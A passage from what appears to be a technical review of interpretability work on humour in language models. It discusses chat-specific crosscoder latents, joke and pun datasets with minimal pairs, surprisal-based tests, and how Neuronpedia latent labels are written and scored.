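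One pair of prompts can't show whether the latent represents the task or the remembered word "summarize", since neither prompt asks for a summary without using that word. It is also unclear why "critique" activates the latent. Perhaps a critique usually begins with a short summary, or the latent responds weakly to any task performed on a supplied text. Another latent, 54087, fires when the model should rewrite or paraphrase text. Measuring both latents on requests to summarise and to paraphrase the same passage would show whether the model distinguishes the two tasks, which SAIF's one-sentence examples could not separate.

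Latent 4622 responds almost equally to "detailed" and "lengthy", so it isn't specific to either word. These prompts don't show whether it responds to detail or length, because a detailed recipe is also a long one. Another latent in the dictionary, 69447, tracks the requested length and peaks when the user asks for a paragraph. A request for a long but superficial answer would be a useful test of both latents.

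Other latents respond to problems in a message rather than the task it sets. Latent 58070 fires when a request lacks necessary information, such as when a user asks for corrections to an essay but forgets to attach it. Latent 14350 fires when the user's message contains false information. Like humour, these problems aren't marked by a fixed set of words, and the model must compare a message with what it has learned to detect a false claim.

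### The joke latent and the template tokens

Minder and colleagues describe the joke latent, number 50586, as firing after jokes or humorous content. Their table of interpretable latents lists each one's ν^ε, ν^r and Δ_norm, with its rank on each measure among the chat-only latents, as well as a percentage called f_template, a description and a reference to example texts. Latent 4622, for instance, has the tenth-lowest ν^r, at 0.08, so the reconstruction of the base model contains very little of it. Its Δ_norm of 0.907 ranks only 93rd, and its base direction is still 19% as long as its chat direction.

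The percentage f_template is the share of a latent's firings that fall on template tokens, which are markers that software inserts around each message before a chat model reads it. They show where a turn begins, whether the user or the model is speaking, and where the turn ends. The f_template is 93.27% for latent 4622 and 68.31% for the joke latent. If 10 of a conversation's 200 tokens belong to the template, a latent that fired at random would have an f_template of 5%. The joke latent's firings are therefore strongly concentrated on the template, but nearly a third are on ordinary text. The percentage doesn't measure how many of the latent's firings follow jokes, or how many jokes it misses.

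Most of the latents with low ν fire mainly on template tokens, so a "chat-specific" latent may represent a concept that the base model also has. A base model has presumably had little or no training on template tokens, so it would not have learned to store useful information there. It could represent a joke on the joke's own words, while the chat model copies that information to the template token that follows. The crosscoder could then correctly identify a latent on that token as chat-specific, even though both models represent the joke. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has shifted.

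Another group's crosscoder, trained on the same models and layer but without the chat template, fits this account. Of its 16,384 latents, 265 (1.6%) were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in the standard crosscoder trained with the template. Its smaller dictionary may also explain part of the difference. Many latents in both counts are mislabelled.

The latent could still be a humour feature even though it fires only after the joke, because a pun isn't complete until its last word. The marker after the message is the first token that shows the message has ended, so it is a sensible place to store an evaluation of the whole message. Work on punctuation by Chauhan and colleagues suggests that models use full stops in a similar way.

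The chat model also prepares its reply at the template tokens. A latent that fires there after a user's joke could therefore represent the coming response, such as laughing, explaining the joke or answering with another, instead of the humour. Two latents for false information suggest that detecting content and preparing a reply can be separate roles. Latents 14350 and 62019 respond to similar content, but 62019 fires mostly on template tokens. Latent 62019 may prepare a correction while 14350 detects the error, though this is a guess based on where they fire.

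Jokes told by the model itself would help to separate recognising a joke from preparing a reply to it, because the user speaks next and the model has no reply to prepare. A latent that fires as strongly after the model's joke as after a user's is more likely to register that a joke has occurred. But it could also be responding to the user's earlier request for a joke, or to the word "joke" in that request, as some latents in public dictionaries do. Conversations in which the user asks for a joke and the model answers with a dull fact would help to test for this.

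User jokes that call for a serious reply would help test whether a latent represents joke recognition or a playful reply style. For example, a user could tell a pun and ask for a German translation or a word count. A latent for recognition should still fire, but one for playful replies should not. In ordinary text, firing on the last word of a pun would suggest recognition, whereas firing on "Haha" at the start of a reply would suggest an output style. The latent may well combine the two, since a chat model rarely has to recognise a joke without responding to it.

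### Tests on groups and on single latents

Minder and colleagues also tested whether chat-specific latents affect the model's output, but mostly in large groups. They began with the base model's activation and changed it for a set S of latents:

h_S = h_base + Σ_{j in S} f_j (d_j^chat − d_j^base)

They passed h_S through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and those of the unmodified chat model. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. Over 512 conversations, the unchanged base activation gave a divergence of 0.282 on whole replies and 1.047 on tokens 2 to 10. Changing all the latents reduced these figures by 59% and 78%, so the crosscoder captures much of the difference between the models, especially at the start of a reply.

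To test whether the more chat-specific latents matter more, the researchers split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ_norm into an upper and a lower half. On whole replies, the upper half lowered the divergence to 0.230 and the lower half to 0.267. On the early tokens, the upper half reduced it by 50% and the lower half by only 6%. With the standard penalty, the ranking did not predict which latents mattered more. The two halves were almost equal on whole replies (0.241 and 0.242), and on the early tokens the lower half left a lower divergence than the upper half (0.619 against 0.740).

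This is good evidence that Δ_norm identifies important latents once BatchTopK has removed the artefacts. It provides almost no evidence about the joke latent, which is one of 1,588 in the upper half. Few of the 512 conversations are likely to contain jokes, so the results would hardly change if this latent had no effect.

Minder and colleagues report steering with single latents for only two, both related to refusal. They added each latent's chat direction to the activations of the user's message and the template tokens, then let the model answer "How do I make cheese?" A latent for harmful requests, added at its highest observed strength, made the model say that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home. A latent for questions based on stereotypes, added at five times its maximum, made the model warn about harmful stereotypes. In both cases the model went on to discuss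 cheese-making. Each refusal matched its latent's label, which is at least some evidence that adding the latent is sufficient to cause that kind of refusal. There is no such evidence for the joke latent, and no test of whether it is necessary.

Later crosscoder studies routinely check individual latents by steering with them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models from different families, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and steers with features whose labels suggest a difference in behaviour. Kassem and colleagues add and subtract each of their top three latents in both the fine-tuned model and the base model. They include the base model because earlier work on misaligned models found directions that exist in both versions but become reliably active only after fine-tuning.

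The same procedure could test latent 50586. If the latent helps produce a playful reply, subtracting it from the markers after a user's pun should make such a reply less likely. If it represents humour, subtracting it should also make the model worse at answering whether the message was a joke, even when the answer must be yes or no. Adding the latent's direction to the base model after an ordinary remark would show whether chat training created a new response to jokes or made the model use one it already had.

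## Funny and serious versions of the same sentence

To check whether a latent such as 50586 responds to humour, researchers need serious texts to compare with the jokes. In most datasets the jokes come from one source and the serious texts from another, so a classifier can score well by recognising the source.

### Reddit jokes and newspaper headlines

In *ColBERT*, Annamoradnejad and Zoghi (2020) combined 100,000 jokes from Reddit with 100,000 headlines from the Huffington Post. To make the two kinds of text look more alike, they kept only texts of similar length and removed the capital letters that headlines use. But the sources remain easy to tell apart. On Hugging Face's *ColBERT Humor Detection* page, one joke is "Starting a cover band called a book so no one can judge us", one headline is about a vet accused of shooting a dog, and another headline ends in "(photos)". A classifier that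 only counted words reached 87.6% accuracy, and the paper's own classifier reached 98.2%.

Their classifier works much like a probe. They left BERT, an older language model from Google, unchanged and trained a small network on the numbers it computes for each sentence. In *You Told Me That Joke Twice*, Baranov, Kniazhevsky and Braslavski (2023) tried the published classifier on other texts. It labelled as funny only 11% of headlines from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, but 95% of the dialogue in the horror series *The Walking Dead*, almost as much as in the sitcom *Friends* (97%). One would expect these results from a classifier that separates headlines from everything else. High accuracy on new texts from the same two sources doesn't rule this out, which matters because researchers later used the same collection to select neurons in Llama 3.1.

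Baranov and colleagues also trained a classifier on a collection in which the jokes average 27 words and the serious articles 779. It scored almost perfectly on that collection, but labelled every text in their extra test sets as funny, including dialogue from a sad Dickens novel. It had probably learned little more than to tell short texts from long ones. General-purpose models without special training did better. The version of ChatGPT they tested called 16% of the horror dialogue and 40% of the sitcom dialogue funny, so it was at least not sorting texts by source.

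A classifier can also fail on new texts because it has learned only one kind of humour. Turgeman, Shani and Shahaf (2025), in *One Joke to Rule them All?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B separately on each of four collections of funny and serious texts. Accuracy was 87% to 97% on the kind of humour used in training and 51% to 75% on the others. For one collection, dad jokes from Reddit, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the serious texts by changing jokes as little as possible. "Why can't milk cartons walk? Because they lactose" became a question with the answer "They lack appendages".

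Models trained on the other three collections averaged only 56% on the dad jokes. Turgeman and colleagues conclude that dad jokes are the most complex humour of the four. But this was the only collection whose serious texts were rewritten jokes, so any cues about a text's source that the models had learned from the other collections would not have helped. Models trained on the dad jokes reached 93% to 94%, perhaps partly because people wrote all the jokes and a language model wrote all the serious versions. Mistral trained on the dad jokes scored 68% to 71% on the other collections, which is modest evidence that different kinds of humour have something in common.

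### Satirical headlines with the joke removed

Peyrard, Borges and colleagues (2021), in *Laughing Heads*, used closely matched texts that people had written. In the online game Unfun.me, players change as little as possible in a satirical headline so that other players will take it for real news. One pair is

- funny: "BP ready to resume oil spilling"
- serious: "BP ready to resume oil drilling"

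The dataset has 23,113 such pairs. Both versions in a pair are headlines of nearly the same length on the same subject, so the classifier can't use the source to tell them apart. The study covers small, older models fine-tuned to recognise humour, and its results may not carry over to current language models without that training.

Peyrard and colleagues tested whether each model could label a single headline as funny or serious, and whether it could pick out the funny version when given both. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time in both tests.

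| Method | One headline | Both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 51.1% | 51.5% |
| GPT-2: less probable means funny | 52.6% | 70.4% |
| BERT unchanged, classifier on top | 53.6% | 68.9% |
| BERT fine-tuned | 64.5% | 76.6% |
| distilBERT (a smaller BERT) fine-tuned | 65.1% | 77.7% |

The third row is closest to *ColBERT*, since both leave BERT unchanged and train a classifier on what it computes. The classifiers differ, but the fall from 98% to 54% suggests that most of the earlier success came from the source of the texts.

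Fine-tuned BERT's accuracy varied with how the funny and serious versions differed, which annotators had recorded for 254 pairs. Given both versions, it picked the funny one 98.9% of the time when the contrast was between obscene and clean, as in a headline about Tiger Woods returning to "sex" rather than "golf". Given only one headline, its accuracy on this type was 58.2%. A model with both versions can choose the one with the rude word, but the word is a weaker clue in a single headline because many serious headlines also mention sex. With both versions, the hardest contrast was between good and bad intentions, at 72.3%. The oil headline is an example, since "spilling" is not an odd word in a headline about BP and the joke depends on the idea that a company would plan to do it.

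A classifier trained on minimal pairs may not work on other kinds of text. Baranov and colleagues trained one on a filtered part of the Unfun.me data, and it labelled 97% of the horror dialogue as funny. It had learned to distinguish satirical headlines from their serious versions, but it hadn't been trained to judge conversations. A joke direction computed from such pairs could have the same fault.

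### The "laughing head"

BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In the version fine-tuned on single headlines, Peyrard and colleagues found that head 6 in layer 10 attends strongly to the word that a player changed to remove the joke. In headlines with exactly one changed token, that token received the most attention from the head in 37% of cases. Random guessing identified the changed token in 8% of cases, always choosing the last token in 12%, and choosing the token with the lowest probability under GPT-2 in 10%.

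The head doesn't attend in the same way to the replacement word in the serious version, so it isn't just following the word's position. It makes this distinction even though the model was never given the two versions together or any indication of which word made a headline funny. However, the head missed the changed word in 63% of cases. When the researchers put a random word in its place, the head's attention was still 60% as strong, so the head responds partly to words that don't fit.

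Attention weights show where a head takes information from, but not how much each token contributes to the head's output or whether later layers use that output. At each token, a head gives every token in the sentence a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of one vector per token. If "spilling" has a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1, while "oil" has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2, then "oil" contributes more to the output (0.4 against 0.08) despite its smaller weight.

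Peyrard and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add a test that doesn't rely on attention. Masking the changed word switched the model's classification from funny to serious in 24% of cases, compared with 13% when another word was masked. The model therefore relies more on the changed word than on others, but masking removes the word from the whole network, so the test doesn't isolate the head's contribution. Measuring that would require switching off the head and checking whether accuracy falls more than when other heads are switched off.

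The head may not be essential. It appears with different random seeds, and distilBERT has a similar one, but RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with improved training, does not. RoBERTa's accuracy on single headlines was still 64.9%, slightly above BERT's, so a model can evidently do this task just as well without relying mainly on one head.

### Puns with the wrong word

Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025), in *Pun Unintended*, tested general-purpose models on puns that no longer work. Their seven models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1, which are far more capable than BERT, though newer models may do better. A pun needs a word with two meanings that both fit the sentence, or a word that sounds like another one. "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" works because "dragon" sounds like "drag on". They replaced the key word in 200 puns in four ways:

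| Replacement | Example for "dragon" |
|---|---|
| Similar in meaning to the pun word | wyvern |
| Similar in meaning to the hidden word | prolong |
| Similar in sound | brag gone |
| Random | tick |

All seven models labelled many of the ruined puns as puns. GPT-4o did best overall, but was right on only 33% of the similar-sounding replacements and 59% of the replacements for the hidden word. Every model was right on at least about 80% of ordinary sentences without puns, so a general tendency to answer yes doesn't explain the errors.

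A second test used both puns and plain sentences in forms that are common in puns. For example, "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke" is a pun, but replacing "a joke" with "chaotic" makes it a plain statement. In the standard test set, 171 of the 173 texts with one of six such forms were puns, so recognising the form is almost enough to classify these texts correctly. Zangari and Marcuzzo built a set of 1,200 texts in which half of the sentences with each form were not puns. Precision, the share of texts labelled as puns that were puns, was 15 to 21 percentage points lower than on the standard set. DeepSeek-R1 found 98% of the puns, but only 70% of the texts it labelled as puns were actually puns.

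The models also had to name the two words behind each supposed pun. Native English speakers checked 80 wrong answers from each of three models. The most common error was claiming a meaning that the sentence didn't support (66 of 80 answers for GPT-4o and 50 for DeepSeek-R1). The second most common was pairing words that don't sound or look enough alike (50 for GPT-4o and 27 for DeepSeek-R1). An answer could contain both errors. Zangari and Marcuzzo suggest that the models reconstruct the original pun, which would explain why they make the most mistakes when the replacement is close to the original word. The models may also have seen many of the original puns in training.

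The results suggest that a humour feature found by contrasting jokes with other texts might instead respond to a phrase such as "I used to be" or to a resemblance to a known joke. Zangari and Marcuzzo found signs of this in RoBERTa's internal representations, where puns from the standard set formed clusters even before fine-tuning. One cluster consisted of puns of the form "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest". The difference between the mean representations of puns and non-puns in this set would partly reflect that cluster. Puns and non-puns that differed by only a few words were poorly separated.

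Researchers could expose this by testing the feature on the dragon sentence and its four altered versions. A feature for working puns should fire only on the original. If it also fires on the "wyvern" version, the researchers should check whether the model answers that this version is a pun. A feature whose activation tracks the model's answers may represent what the model classifies as a pun, including its mistakes. A feature that fires even when the model correctly answers that the sentence is not a pun more likely responds to the sentence's form.

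### Surprise and double meaning

Minimal pairs remove differences in source, but the funny version still tends to contain the less expected word. In the headline experiment, choosing the version to which GPT-2 assigned a lower probability identified the funny one 70.4% of the time. A direction computed from these pairs might therefore represent surprise.

According to incongruity theory, a long-standing account of humour, a joke sets up an expectation and then violates it. The linguist Victor Raskin added that the text must fit two opposed interpretations. If this is right, a model might recognise jokes by combining a signal for surprise with one for double meaning, without a separate feature for humour.

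The usual measure of surprise is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word:

surprisal(w) = −ln p(w)

A word with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, one with probability 0.5 has 0.69, and one with probability 0.001 has 6.9. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) uses the example of a sentence about the capital of France that ends with "Tokyo". That ending has a high surprisal but isn't a joke.

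Xie, Li and Pu (2020), in *Uncertainty and Surprisal Jointly Deliver the Punchline*, tested how well surprise identifies jokes. They took 1,526 two-sentence jokes and 1,526 pairs of consecutive sentences from other texts, treating the first sentence as the set-up and the second as the punchline. For a punchline of n tokens, they used GPT-2 to compute

S = −(1/n) Σ_i ln p_i(y_i)

U = −(1/n) Σ_i Σ_w p_i(w) ln p_i(w)

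where y_i is the actual token at position i and p_i(w) is the probability of token w there. S is the average surprisal, and U measures how uncertain the model is before it reads each token. If two words have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the uncertainty is 0.33, and the surprisal is 2.3 if the unlikely word appears. With probabilities of 0.5 each, both values are 0.69. The second case has more uncertainty, but the first can bring a bigger surprise.

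Jokes had slightly higher values on both measures. A classifier using surprisal alone was right 55.7% of the time, one using uncertainty 57.4%, and one using both 58.3%. A classifier based on word vectors reached 82.3%, and adding both measures raised it only to 83.7%. Average surprise is therefore far from enough to identify a joke. Xie and colleagues still count the results as support for incongruity theory, because their measures beat older ones such as alliteration.

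Averaging may hide some of the effect. If one token in a ten-token punchline has a surprisal of 8 and the others have 2, the average is 2.6, which is well within the normal range. But the theory predicts that the most surprising words will come at the end of a sentence, and *Dark & Stormy* (2025) reports that in standard humour datasets they occur more often in the first half, with only a small peak at the end. Early words may be hard to predict only because the model has little context for them.

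Some classifiers seem to label text as funny because it is surprising. Baranov and colleagues replaced the last noun in serious texts with a similar-sounding word, so that "hornets" in a proverb about the law became "hairnets", for example. A classifier trained on headlines that people had edited to be funny changed its label to funny in 49% of cases. The one trained on Unfun.me did so in only 2.3%, so training on minimal pairs doesn't always produce a classifier that labels odd words as funny.

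The evidence on double meaning is weaker still. In *Jokes Aside*, De Ponte (2026) measured how close a pun's two meanings are and whether both fit equally well. In one pun, a glazier tells a patient that he has come to "feel your pane". An OpenAI model wrote a serious sentence for each meaning, one about a pane in a window and one about pain in a hospital. De Ponte then compared each word with its sentence using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. He calls the difference between the two similarities symmetry, so similarities of 0.7 and 0.6 give a symmetry of 0.1. Another measure compares the pun with each serious sentence.

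These measures failed to predict how funny people found the jokes. On a set of 521 jokes, the best classifier was right 57.1% of the time, below the 61.5% of earlier work using simple word counts and dictionary data. On 263 jokes from Reddit it reached 41.8%, while always guessing the most common rating would give about 40%. De Ponte notes that the highest-rated jokes had symmetry close to zero and suggests that this may be necessary but not sufficient for a good joke. But only 14 of the Reddit jokes were in the top two of five classes, so there is little evidence for this. For the glazier and similar puns, symmetry also compares "pane" and "pain" only with the invented sentences, so it does not measure how well either meaning fits the joke.

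The study doesn't refute the idea that models recognise jokes by their double meanings. All of its texts were jokes, so it tested what makes one joke funnier than another. Its vectors also came from separate models that represent whole texts, not from the activations of a model reading a punchline.

### Separating humour from surprise

The Unfun.me pairs offer a good way to tell a humour feature from a surprise feature. In about 30% of them, GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to the serious version than to the funny one. If this holds for the model under study, a surprise feature should fire more strongly on the serious version of these pairs, and a humour feature on the funny version. The test set has 1,867 pairs, so roughly 550 would be of this kind.

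A second test would vary surprise, double meaning and form separately. The table gives the expected result for four kinds of feature.

| Text | Humour | Surprise | Double meaning | Joke form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I used to be a banker, but I lost interest." | on | varies | on | on |
| "I used to be a banker, but I lost my job." | off | off | off | on |
| "I used to be a banker, but I lost my passport." | off | on | off | on |
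| "We met at the bank." | off | off | on | off |
| "My banker has resigned. He lost interest." | on | varies | on | off |

The puns vary in how surprising their endings are, because a model may have learned a joke well enough to predict its ending. Experimenters would therefore measure the surprisal of each ending in the model being tested and choose unfunny endings with surprisal that matches the puns. People would also have to rate how funny the texts are, since some readers may find the passport funny.

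With many such texts, one can estimate how much of a feature's strength surprise explains:

strength = a + b × surprisal + c × funny

where "funny" is 1 for a joke and 0 otherwise. Suppose that unfunny endings with surprisals of 2 and 6 give strengths of 1 and 3, so b is 0.5 and a is 0. If a pun with a surprisal of 6 also gives 3, then c is 0 and the feature responds only to surprise. If the pun gives 8, then c is 5, and surprise can't account for the difference. The experimenters should read the feature both at the last word, where the surprise occurs, and at the full stop after it.

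As with latent 50586, one could then remove the feature and ask the model whether each text is a joke. As a control, one could also ask whether the ending was unexpected, because removing a humour feature should leave those answers largely unchanged.

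## Humour features in public feature dictionaries

Candidates for such tests are easy to find on Neuronpedia, the website where He and colleagues looked up their French latents. Visitors can search more than 50 million latents and other directions, several of which have labels such as "instances of humor". At least one of these latents can respond only to a word like "jokes". Others fire too often to be responding only to such a word, but their statistics don't show whether they detect humour, discussion of comedy or a chatty style.

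### What a latent's page shows

Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains that a latent's page shows a label written by a language model, the texts on which the latent fires most strongly, and the tokens whose scores its direction raises or lowers most. Visitors can also test the latent on their own text there. The activation density is the share of tokens on which the latent is active. For all but one of the latents below, it was apparently measured on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens.

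The promoted tokens are those with the highest u_t · d, the same calculation that linked SAIF's last-layer latents to French words. They indicate what a latent would make the model write, but not what activates it.

| Model | Latent | Where researchers read it | Most promoted tokens | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12019 | before layer 0 | jokes, joke, laughs | 0.015% |
| GPT-2 small | 6094 | before layer 11 | iness, geoning, ophobic | 0.210% |
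| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72436 | after layer 11 | joke, jokes, Joker | 0.008% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2121 | after layer 19 | laughter, laughs, laugh | 0.308% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8470 | after layer 21 | humor, humour, jokes | 0.974% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22043 | after layer 26 | humor, humour, comedy | 1.214% |

### A latent that can only read the word

Latent 12019 is the clearest case, because its dictionary reads GPT-2's activations before the first layer. No attention has taken place, so the activation at a token contains only the numbers for that token and for its position in the text. The latent's strength is

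f = ReLU(e · (token + position) + b)

where e is the latent's encoder weights and b is its offset. "She told three jokes" and "He hates bad jokes" therefore give exactly the same strength at the last word. The pun about the banker who lost interest contains no word of this kind, and the latent has no way to detect it.

On Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5 Turbo labels this latent "instances of jokes" and GPT-4o-mini labels it "references to jokes". The second label is closer, but "the word 'jokes' and perhaps its relatives" would be more accurate. The latent is active on 0.015% of tokens, or about one in 6,700, which is also plausible for a latent that responds to a word. By comparison, a Neuronpedia latent for the name "Max" is active on 0.010% of tokens.

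Latent 72436 in the instruct model looks similar. Neuronpedia labels it "joke", and its direction promotes "Joker", the comic-book villain's name, as well as "joke". This suggests a family of similar words rather than humour. But by layer 11 attention has brought in plenty of context, so the latent could respond to jokes, which the architecture rules out for latent 12019. The promotion of "Joker" also doesn't show that the latent fires on that word. Anyone could check by typing a sentence that mentions the Joker into the test box.

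### What density can and cannot show

The three latents in the base Llama model fire much more often. According to Neuronpedia, latent 2121 fires on one token in 325, latent 8470 on one in 103, and latent 22043 on one in 82. Words such as "humor" and "joke" are surely much rarer than that in ordinary web text, so the last two latents must often fire on other words. The tokens that latent 2121 promotes include the Chinese character for "laugh", so its direction isn't tied to English spelling. Latent 22043 also promotes "satire".

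Each layer has its own dictionary, and nothing shows that the three latents are stages of one process leading from laughter in layer 19 to a general idea of comedy in layer 26. Funny passages could explain why they fire so often, but so could reviews of comedies, informal blog posts or weak responses to unrelated text.

Density does set limits on how well a latent could detect humour. If p is the share of tokens in humorous passages and d is the density, then

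- the share of firings that fall on humour is at most p/d
- the share of humorous tokens on which the latent fires is at most d/p

If 0.5% of tokens are humorous, at most 41% of latent 22043's firings could be correct, and latent 72436 could fire on at most 1.6% of humorous tokens. If 2% are humorous, latent 22043 could be right every time but would still miss at least 39% of humorous tokens. The densities are therefore weak evidence of how well either latent detects humour without an estimate of the share of humorous tokens, which would require people to judge a large sample of web text.

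A good joke detector could also fire only on the last token of a joke, roughly as the chat-only latent 50586 seems to do. If 0.5% of tokens belong to jokes and a joke averages 40 tokens, such a detector would fire on one token in 8,000, a density of 0.0125%. That lies between the densities of latents 12019 and 72436, so a low density is as consistent with a punchline detector as with a detector for a particular word.

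Latent 72436 comes from a dictionary of 131,072 latents, four times the size of those for the base model. Larger dictionaries tend to divide a broad feature into narrower ones. Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, had one, two and eleven latents for San Francisco, from the smallest dictionary to the largest. A lower density may therefore partly reflect the size of the dictionary.

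### How language models label and score latents

Neuronpedia has two different labels for latent 6094. GPT-3.5 Turbo described it as "phrases related to humor and lightheartedness", and GPT-4o-mini as words for various forms of "joke" or "humor". A playful remark that contains no such word should activate the latent under the first label but not under the second. The promoted tokens don't show which label is more accurate, since they are mostly word endings such as "iness" and "iest". The latent may fire partway through words like "goofiness", but this is a guess.

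Both labels come from Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, which adapts a method developed at OpenAI and described in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). It gives a language model texts that activate the latent, as a list of tokens with their activation strengths, and asks for a description. The method used by EleutherAI, a research group, instead highlights the strongest tokens within the running text. The label "joke" for latent 72436 comes from Neuronpedia's *np_max-act*, which shows the strongest token with about 24 tokens of context and asks for a short answer. Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits* also shows the tokens the latent promotes, which mixes evidence about what activates a latent with evidence about what it makes the model write.

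A description based only on activating texts can easily be too broad. If a latent fires on the word "joke" and most of the sample texts are about comedians, the label "humour" fits every example. Labels for instruction features can have the same fault. One Neuronpedia label, from the same dictionary as latent 72436, begins with the tokens "description" and "descriptions" but then equates them with instructions to describe something.

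To score a label, researchers give it to another language model and test how well that model can predict when the latent fires. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes three versions:

- Simulation asks for the strength at each token and measures the correlation with the real strengths, from −1 to 1.
- Detection asks which passages activate the latent.
- Fuzzing highlights some tokens in a passage and asks whether they are the ones that activate it.

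Neuronpedia's fuzzing score, *eleuther_fuzz*, uses 100 passages that activate the latent, spread across weak and strong activations, and 100 non-activating passages with random tokens highlighted. It is the average of the scoring model's accuracies on the two groups. If the model is right about 80 of the first group and 90 of the second, the label scores (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85.

This score may not separate a word from a concept. If a latent fires only on "joke", a scoring model given the label "the word 'joke'" will accept the activating passages and reject the random ones, but a model given the label "humour" will probably do much the same, since "joke" is related to humour. Jokes that don't contain the word would distinguish the two labels, but they are rare in a random sample, so a fairer test would add them deliberately.

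*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) makes a related comparison for 49 Neuronpedia features, 43 of which had two labels. It scores the competing labels on two collections of text and checks whether the same label scores higher on both. For latent 6094, one collection could be light-hearted passages without humour words. Scores also vary with the scoring procedure, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* attributes most of the variance in scores to choices about that procedure.

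OpenAI acknowledged that even a high-scoring explanation describes only a correlation, so it may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, and that it leaves out the effects on the rest of the network. To address the second problem, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses intervention scoring, which evaluates what happens when an experimenter changes the feature.

### Coffee and coffins

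*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tests how far such labels can be trusted. It tries to reproduce the main results that Templeton and colleagues reported for Claude 3 Sonnet, using Llama 3.1 8B and the set of dictionaries that contains latents 2121, 8470 and 22043.

The basic results held up. A coffee latent in layer 18 fired on coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese, and it fired more strongly as relevance to coffee increased across four groups of sentences. When the researchers amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with "coffee" instead of "a margarita". When they suppressed it, the model no longer mentioned coffee in a sentence about a Swedish breakfast. Some of the more abstract latents also behaved as labelled, including one for sadness and regret, which turned a cheerful account of summer into a complaint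 about having to go to the beach.

Other labels failed. A latent in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" fires on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When this latent was suppressed, a story about a funeral mentioned a "casket" instead of a "coffin". A latent labelled as being about Morocco also fired on "morsel" and "morals". Amplifying it changed the answer to a question about North Africa from Algeria to Morocco, and a researcher who tried only that prompt would have accepted the label. On another prompt, amplifying it made the model write repeatedly about the morning.

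Context caused a different kind of error. A latent labelled as being about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", fired after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison, but not on "coffee" alone. Ronge and colleagues also wrote a list of ten terms to match each of the five coffee latents in layer 18. The matching latent had the strongest response for only two of the five lists.

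They found several latents that fire on more than 90% of all tokens, despite having specific labels. One, supposedly about climate change, has a density of 96.67%. Latent 22043's density is far lower, at 1.2%, but the example shows that a latent with a plausible label can fire more often than the label can explain.

Steering was also erratic. Adding a tennis latent at strength 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only strength 2 produced tennis. The tennis label could still be correct, because a tennis direction that also slightly favours other sports can produce this sequence. Suppose that baseball, soccer and tennis start with scores of 5, 4.5 and 3, and that each unit of steering adds 0.2, 0.8 and 1.8 respectively. At strength 1 the scores are 5.2, 5.3 and 4.8, so soccer wins. At strength 2 they are 5.4, 6.1 and 6.6, so tennis wins. A pigeon latent that made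 the model name the American robin at strengths of 2, 5 and 10 is harder to explain this way.

Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and tried only a few prompts on each, so the study doesn't show how common these failures are. The failures are still evidence that a feature's label needs checking, and the researchers recommend focusing on how a feature affects the output.

Defenders of SAEs can reply that a latent may be sound even if its label is bad. The "coff" latent behaved consistently in both tests, since it fired on "coffin" and suppressing it removed "coffin". Jørgensen and Hansen's success with labels from Stack Exchange tags also suggests that better labels can make latents more useful. *Position* (2025) defends SAEs more broadly, conceding that they may be less effective for acting on known concepts but arguing that they are powerful for discovering unknown ones. This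 argument offers limited support for a supposed humour latent, because researchers already had the concept of humour in mind. It would support a different project, such as searching all the latents that fire on jokes for distinctions nobody had thought to test.

### Reading a latent from its weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, interpret latents without any sample texts. For each latent they calculate two scores for every token t:

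input score = e · x_t

output score = u_t · norm(d)

Here x_t is the list of numbers that represents the token before the first layer, and norm is the model's final rescaling. The input score estimates which tokens switch the latent on, and the output score estimates which tokens it promotes. For latent 12019, the input score, position and offset together would fully explain when it fires. In later layers, the input score is only a rough guide because the activation also contains what earlier layers have added.

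They then counted the latents whose top tokens form a coherent group. In Llama 3.1 8B, many latents pass this test on the input side in the first layers, but almost none do after the first third of the network. On the output side, the share rises from near zero in the early layers to over 50% in the last. Neuronpedia's promoted tokens are also output scores, so the lists for latents 2121, 8470 and 22043 come from layers where such lists increasingly indicate what the model will write. Around layer 11, where latent 72436 is, fewer than 1% of latents pass on either side. This is a reason to give the "Joker" list little weight, although the result is for the base model.

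Liu and Deng checked the output scores by removing latents. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing a latent that had passed changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable latent that had failed. The median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for latents that had passed and 0.02 to 0.13 for those that had failed, so the promoted tokens describe a real effect.

However, their criteria favour latents for specific words over latents for concepts. A latent passes only if its top ten tokens are similar in both spelling and meaning. "Joke", "jokes" and "joked" meet this condition much better than "humor", "comedy" and "satire", so a latent for humour in general could fail. Liu and Deng also identified latents that mainly affect where the next layer's attention goes. A latent that marked a punchline for later tokens to attend to could be one of these.

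### Writing text to fit a direction

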